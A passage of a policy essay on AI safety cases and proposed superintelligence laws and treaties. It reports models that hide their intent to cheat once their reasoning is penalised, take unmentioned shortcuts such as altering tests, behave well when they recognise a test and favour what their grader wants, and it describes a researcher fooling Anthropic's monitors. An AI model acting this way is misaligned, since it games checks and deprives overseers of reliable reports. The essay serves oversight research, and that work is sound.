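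Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases begin too late, when the model is ready for release. Aerospace engineers base their case for an engine's safety on the choices they made throughout its design as well as on its test results. OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Feakins paper appeared, and its September 2026 guidelines for training runs also cover how staff should investigate signs of misalignment.

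### How people monitor a model's reasoning

OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second AI system reads this text and alerts staff if it finds, say, a plan to fake a test result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and answers.

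The method works because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. To solve a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long division. METR examined the design of the most capable model at each of the four companies and concluded that none could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

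A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company by acting as a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, which are the equivalent of a model's chain of thought. METR thinks that with access they would have caught the attack almost at once. The defences were therefore much stronger against a model that had to plan in writing than against one that could plan silently.

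This advantage may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "new and fragile" opportunity. Pachocki co-wrote the paper with other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Google's accidental penalty

Reinforcement learning can make written reasoning misleading. Suppose a model sometimes takes a shortcut, such as changing a test so that its faulty program passes. If the developer lowers the model's reward whenever its chain of thought mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

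Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts and shown a large improvement.

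Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had already seen the same effect in deliberate experiments. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned to hide the intention but still often cheated.

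A monitorability rule could encourage the same problem, because a developer whose model needs readable reasoning to pass has a motive to train it to write reasoning that looks innocent. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but Google's penalty was unintentional. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the training process and compare what the model wrote with what it did.

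### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the monitor can identify the method the model used. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can spot a feature of the result, such as a security flaw in a program.

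Their score multiplies the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches by the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. One that catches 95% of harmful actions and clears 99% of harmless ones gets a high score, 0.94, but most of its alarms could still be false. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million actions it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and tired staff might start to ignore the alarms. A pass mark should therefore limit false alarms separately, and take account of how many alarms staff can investigate.

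OpenAI deals with part of this problem by checking in stages. In the system it described in August, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The investigators read the available reasoning and the full record of the model's actions before the system alerts staff.

### Has Astra already crossed the first threshold?

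GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is more capable than its predecessor, Sol, but harder to monitor. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI confirms in its own documentation that reading the chain of thought works substantially less well for Astra. The model can do much more without writing anything down, and it has more control over what it writes. Earlier models struggled to reshape their reasoning when OpenAI tested them for this kind of control.

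OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability. It denies that the cause was pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the model's design, including recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times for each token. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI didn't consider another possible cause: newer training data may contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

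The cause matters for the proposed threshold. If one training choice made Astra hard to read, OpenAI could reverse it and continue. If monitorability falls whenever capability rises, developers are either close to the first threshold or already past it, and none can pass it properly until researchers find another way to monitor models. METR's reassuring finding about silent reasoning was only about six months old when Astra came out, and a safety case that relied on it would have needed urgent revision.

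OpenAI has not proposed a score that would count as failure, so nobody can say whether Astra would pass. Europe already has some of the reporting that a threshold needs. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that the 2025 paper on monitorability asked developers to measure and report it, and that under the EU's code of practice developers file this report with the European Commission's AI Office.

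### How many clean tests are enough?

Even perfect test results leave room for rare failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about

p ≈ 3/n

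After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At that rate, a million uses would mean about 1,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

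The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 30 scenarios and run 100 slightly different versions of each, the 3,000 runs may be little more informative than 30 independent trials, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10%. A system that is trying to escape might also need to succeed only once. It might behave well thousands of times while it waited for an opportunity, so its failures would not be random.

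### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 was also less likely to act covertly when it identified the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

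Passing a test may show only that a model has worked out what the test rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what they believed their grader wanted as reinforcement learning went on, even over the wishes of users or OpenAI's leaders.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 reveal how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. By the rule of three, its true failure rate in such situations could be as high as 3/300, or 1%, ten times the original figure. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or use records of ordinary work inside the company, but a superintelligence might notice clues that no tester had thought to remove.

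### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal what a model keeps out of its answers and written reasoning. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the model's system card (the report on its safety tests), researchers found internal patterns linked to recognising artificial scenarios and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is useful evidence for a safety case because it shows that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

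Current interpretability methods fall well short of showing that a model has no harmful goals. Researchers can build a detector for a pattern they know about, but a detector that finds nothing doesn't rule out patterns they have never seen. *Safety Cases*, a guide to the subject, describes a type of safety case in which researchers understand the final model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, and says that interpretability "could eventually enable" this. For now, internal detectors are more useful as alarms, which is how OpenAI uses them, than as proof of safety.

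### METR's staff at Anthropic

How far a safety case can be trusted depends on who checks it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators would have to work inside the company and see how it trains, uses and monitors its models.

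Anthropic has given six METR employees this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

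METR's right to publish is fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto its conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. For the October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust because of the redactions.

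METR had accepted weaker terms earlier in the year. Companies in its Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without outsiders knowing until they approved the use of their private information. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

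Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR has nevertheless publicly questioned Anthropic's conclusions, as it did over the AI-research threshold in August. METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, represent a state that can fine or close a bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

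### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the extracts from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
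| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors may follow | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Sets its own priorities, but only within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
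| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to find and fix problems in training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's task comes close to a small safety case. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine control, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim that models have not tried to undermine control during internal use. Finding no attempts would be much weaker support for that claim if the models' reasoning would not reveal them.

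Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

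The ban on publishing results about internal models would leave a serious gap in any rule on superintelligence. The first system to cross the threshold will probably be an internal model, so the board committee might learn of a problem that Transluce could not disclose publicly. A regulator could close this gap by requiring assessors to send it their full findings in confidence.

Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, and he compares Goodfire's role to contract work. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

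Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but makes less sense for a finding that a training run is out of control, because a regulator would need to know that at once.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

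Two regulators could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case if they place the burden of proof on different parties. Suppose the law allows no more than one serious failure in a million uses, and a developer reports 3,000 trials without one. If the regulator has to show that the system is dangerous, the developer can go ahead, because the trials produced no failures to cite as evidence. If the developer has to show that the system is safe, these trials are not enough, because the results are compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses.

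The developer is better placed than a regulator to produce evidence because it has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them. A regulator that had to prove danger would depend on information from the company it was trying to stop, and that company would have a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. OpenAI itself says that certain safety standards should come first if it can't meet them without slowing the growth of capability, and it has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

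How much proof to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A needless delay might hold back new medicines and other benefits, while a wrong approval might be impossible to reverse. If an irreversible failure would be 10,000 times as bad as a year's delay, then a risk of more than one in 10,000 would justify waiting a year, provided that the wait removed nearly all of the risk. But nobody can measure that risk well. Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from weapons-related misuse of Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain" because there was so little historical data, and Gemini 3 Pro is far weaker than a superintelligence.

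### Demanding proof that science cannot supply

No developer could make a convincing safety case for a superintelligence today. Tests can miss rare failures, models can detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, and interpretability methods can't yet make up for these weaknesses. A law that required such a case would therefore act as a ban until the science improved.

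Opponents can fairly say that legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly, since companies would otherwise spend years preparing applications that could not succeed. An impossible standard may also lead to the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about, in which a document merely approves a decision managers have already made. They report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt sees a similar danger in AI safety cases and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. A capable model could make the problem worse by helping to write a persuasive case for its own release.

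On the other side, the lack of a scientific method for telling whether a superintelligence would stay under control is part of the danger, which makes it a strange reason to let a dangerous project continue. The requirement would also give the richest AI companies a strong reason to pay for the missing research, whereas they would gain from leaving the question unanswered if regulators had to prove danger.

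A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use, not that it is perfectly safe. METR made a limited claim of this kind, backed by evidence, when it found that agents in early 2026 could not have survived a determined shutdown. A regulator could approve a new system in steps, starting with a short period of research on an isolated computer and extending the scope only as the evidence improved. If the developer could not make a convincing case even for the first step, it would have to wait.

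## What would laws and treaties on superintelligence require?

Only a law or treaty could make every developer wait until it had a convincing safety case. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on the technology, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose one. Scher and colleagues propose that countries cap the computation that AI can use, as does Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes duties that increase with a system's abilities. Amodei wants duties for every new frontier model.

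| Proposal | What it forbids or requires | What sets it off | Enforcer | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No development of superintelligence | Any attempt | Not stated | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development | The bill becoming law | A new cabinet-level agency | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | The pause ends once the agency has rules in place; the ban has no stated end |
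| Scher and colleagues | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Training above 10^22 FLOP (approval) or 10^24 FLOP (ban) | Member states, led by the US and China | National penalties for people; sanctions or force against states | A long record of success in alignment research, among other things |
| Aguirre | Caps on training and on running AI | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | National regulators, then an international agency | Loss of permission to use chips; heavy liability | International agreement, for example after proof of safety |
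| Future of Life Institute | Safety evidence that gets stricter by tier | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, then computation | National authorities | Not stated | For the top tier, international agreement |
| Amodei | Risk assessments, tests, resident evaluators and a limit on the pace of progress | A new frontier model | Government agencies and licensed testers | A block on training or release; ordinary liability | Not stated |

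### The Statement's two conditions

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement in late 2025, but it does not specify who would judge when its conditions are met. A survey is the obvious way to look for a scientific consensus. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. If a law defined consensus as nine in ten experts putting that risk below 1%, those responses would have fallen far short.

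The result would also depend on whom the government surveyed. A poll of all AI researchers would include thousands whose salaries depend on building more capable systems. A poll of safety specialists would over-represent people who entered the field because they were worried about AI's risks. A standing panel like the one that assesses climate science could examine the evidence instead of counting opinions, though governments would then argue about its members. Even a consensus would only establish that somebody could build superintelligence safely, so a particular company would still have to show that it was doing so.

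Public support is easier to measure but harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll by the newsletter Transformer, which found that American voters want their next president to back an AI slowdown. Someone can want a slowdown without wanting a ban, and opinions may change after an accident or a medical breakthrough. A vote in a national legislature would be a firmer test, but it would exclude people in other countries, who would share the risk.

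MIRI's draft treaty offers more concrete conditions for lifting restrictions. They include an alignment research field that has been solving problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. An outsider could check a research record more easily than the prevailing mood, though success with weaker systems might not show that the methods would work on stronger ones.

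### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set up

The Act combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI development" in general. According to Sanders and Casar, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Its end would therefore depend on the government's readiness rather than the state of safety science. A president could end the pause within months by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished.

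The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems from training onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies that broke the rules. They compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. However, a prosecutor under the Act would have to prove that a program met a disputed definition, rather than point to physical evidence such as bomb parts or uranium.

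The Act would also commit the United States to seek similar bans abroad, with export controls to hold back countries that refused. The American ban would apply even if other countries had not adopted one, which is the most serious objection to it. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei has a similar worry about authoritarian states in general.

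The Future of Life Institute replies that an uncontrollable AI would endanger the country that built it more than any rival could, so no country would gain by building it first. This argument will persuade only governments that already believe they would lose control, because a government that trusted its engineers to keep control of the AI would still want a six-month lead.

Opponents also object that a ban would mean giving up benefits. The institute answers that specialised tools such as AlphaFold could provide almost all the benefits people hope to get from AGI. That argument was more convincing in early 2025 than it is now, because the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 came from general-purpose models. Nobody has shown that specialised tools would have produced the same results later, though they might have.

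The Act's chances are poor for now. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

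### MIRI's draft treaty

A worldwide halt would avoid the six-month problem if countries could check on one another. MIRI's 15-article draft agreement relies mainly on counting computation.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
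| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not improve them much. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes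 most of the advanced ones.

The figure of 16 comes from the time a hidden cluster would need. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second, so they would reach the forbidden level after

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years. They would need only about a week to reach 10^22.

Better training methods would soon undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the registration threshold for clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, it would fall below one chip within two years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider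 both wrong and impractical.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research, though they say this is "normally a bad idea". The treaty would restrict research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips, but allow research on specific applications such as drug discovery. Each country would punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues accept that spies could miss such a group.

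The treaty would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the only initial members of its executive council, which could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own secret laboratory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence operation, with full access to the treaty's records.

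If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power might break that promise if its own data centre were bombed. So between the United States and China, the treaty would depend on much the same threats as the two countries could make without it, although its inspections would give them better evidence and more warning.

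Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their treaty. Countries would give up useful AI, investors would lose money, the United States would lose its lead, and secrets could leak to inspectors. The treaty could also help authoritarian governments, though they think an unregulated race would help such governments more. Because the chips would still exist, a country that left the treaty could restart quickly. The plan also relies on AI needing enormous amounts of computation, and they warned in 2025 that this was beginning to change. They believed the plan would have been technically sufficient at the time but admitted that neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty.

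### Aguirre's higher caps

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training cap 1,000 times as high as MIRI's. He would also limit how fast AI may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit applies to a whole system of connected networks, so a company couldn't escape it by splitting one system into thousands of cooperating agents. Most definitions of superintelligence don't resolve this problem.

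Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps in four steps:

1. The US government asks companies to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP.
2. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and makes chip manufacturers build in controls.
3. The United States, China and other chip-making countries create an international agency.
4. Chips report directly to that agency, and its members give the caps legal force.

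The controls would work through the hardware. A chip in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it was. If it answered a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it could be no more than 150 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Phones already contain similar security features. Scher and colleagues are more cautious and would keep human inspectors on site, since the owners of today's chips could probably get round remote controls.

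Aguirre also counts the compute used to train a large model towards the total for any small model trained on its answers, which closes one loophole in ordinary compute thresholds.

The cap is already outdated. It would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which took less than a tenth of the computation it allows. If training has become six times as efficient each year since the essay appeared in March 2025, developers now need only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would then have taken 10^27. Aguirre foresaw this problem, writing that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if efficiency in leading systems rose even 2.5-fold a year, as it had in image recognition, and that the agency might have to lower the cap or switch to rules based on capability. He also concedes that the plan would look rather like nationalising computing power and would provoke objections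 about privacy.

His second tool is liability. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful. Executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Liability gives companies a reason to hold back before regulators are ready, and a judge could order them to stop dangerous work. It is less useful against the worst outcomes, because a lawsuit needs a surviving victim and a company that can afford to pay.

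### Risk tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks with little supervision. Generality is breadth, including the ability to learn new tasks. Intelligence is expert-level performance.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
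|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | Nothing | Safety audits |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as OpenAI's o3 | Registration | An approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that people can control it, including a permanent off-switch |
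| 4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A graded scale like this reduces the consequences of small errors in classification. It would also encourage companies to build tools that lack one of the three properties, such as an expert medical system that can't act alone.

Agents sold in December 2026 can work alone for hours, handle many subjects and match experts in several. The institute placed o3 in Tier 2 in early 2025, but today's leading agents arguably belong in Tier 3. Their developers would then need a mathematical proof of controllability, which nobody can produce for a large neural network. The institute hoped that AI would soon write programs simple enough to verify mathematically. Until it does, Tier 3 effectively bans deploying AGI. Aguirre's later version requires a safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, which is still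 more than any developer can offer today.

Superintelligence has no tier of its own. A system is in Tier 4 if it used a great deal of computation, regardless of what it can do. A superintelligence that used less computation would be in Tier 3, along with AI that equalled human experts.

### Amodei's rules for every frontier model

Amodei presents five principles for a US law. One is the waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. The others would change what happens inside companies much sooner than a ban on superintelligence would. According to Stanton, a developer would have to assess risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or used one internally. It would also have to report serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

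Government agencies, or testers they license, would check a model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use, following a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Independent evaluators would also work inside every frontier company. The law would also moderate how fast capability advances across the industry. This would require an agreed measure of capability, and the companies still disagree on one.

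These rules have no special level for superintelligence, but the power to block internal training would let a government stop a company before it finished building a superintelligence. How much this protected people would depend on how much risk officials were willing to accept. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz's main complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. If no amount of care would make a superintelligence safe, the only useful part of the framework would be the power to block training.

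Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states adopt stricter rules, and that following it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei would keep ordinary liability, under which victims usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. That would be very hard to show if a system did harm in a way that even its developer didn't understand. Aguirre's strict liability would remove this requirement, but it would also hold some developers liable when they had done everything right.

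### What each plan assumes about rivals

The proposals differ most on whether rival countries will cooperate. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will both come to fear superintelligence enough to stop, and can then persuade or compel other countries to do the same. Aguirre's plan likewise depends on both governments deciding independently that they don't want it. Sanders and Casar would have the United States stop first and try to persuade other countries to join. Amodei expects to slow down at home while preventing China from obtaining advanced chips, using data centres remotely or stealing model weights. His plan works only if those controls preserve a large enough lead to allow time for safety work.

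*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, assumes very little goodwill between major powers. It argues that no major power would let a rival gain control of a superintelligence. Each would sabotage the other's project first, by spoiling a training run, attacking its computers or, in the extreme case, striking the data centre. Because they all expect this, none of them should try to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It proposes combining this deterrence with controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and investment to keep the United States competitive.

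Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, but rivals must be able to spot a dangerous project in time and agree on what counts as one. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run that will produce a superintelligence is hard to recognize, because it looks much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to act against a dangerous one. Sabotage also does nothing about a superintelligence that a country builds by accident.

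RAND's 2026 plan, "Freedom of Action", does not rely on any single view of rivals. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as setting out seven strategies in three families. The first family tries to live with superintelligence, through American dominance, joint development with China, or preparation and voluntary coordination. The second tries to prevent it, through a verified global halt or by destroying foreign projects, with hardened settlements for survivors if all else fails. The third has one strategy, which is to accelerate and trust competition to produce safety. Clark thinks the United States is currently accelerating, and compares this to improving a car's engine while ignoring its brakes.

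The choice depends on five uncertainties, three of them about rivals: whether countries can restrain themselves together, whether one country can suppress another's AI programme, and whether one country could gain a decisive lead. MIRI's treaty requires that joint restraint be possible, while deterrence requires that one country be able to suppress another's programme. RAND would keep all of these options open.

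The weakness of this approach is that waiting eliminates some options. Scher and colleagues warn that hidden chips, secret state facilities and more efficient methods will make a halt harder to verify each year. If a government waits for certainty about China, inspectors may no longer be able to verify a halt. To keep a treaty possible, governments would have to start registering chips well before deciding whether to sign one.

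### The laws now in force

No major AI law gives superintelligence its own category. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, but not superintelligence. A company offering a superintelligent general-purpose model on the European market would have the same kinds of duties as providers of today's largest models. Aguirre criticises the Act for controlling what companies offer in Europe without preventing them from building superintelligence elsewhere, and for exempting military AI.

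California's Senate Bill 53 comes a little closer, since the catastrophes it covers include a model that escapes its developer's control. It requires transparency and incident reports, but developers don't need permission to build a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The law's effect will depend largely on how the state applies it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect those choices to influence AI policy well beyond California (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

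The federal government has no comparable statute, but a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current practice.

That bill is one of three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress at the start of December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

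| Bill | Distinctive feature | Who tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards, and power to limit how fast a company's models improve | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model before release | Independent organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

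None of them bans superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent it, because its regulator could order a company to stay below a set rate of progress and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. By comparison, OpenAI's models came close to the company's Critical level for cyberattacks 16 months after it defined that level.

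### The United Nations and China

International action consists mainly of appeals and first steps. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't compel any country to take part, and a framework for AI risks in general might not treat superintelligence separately.

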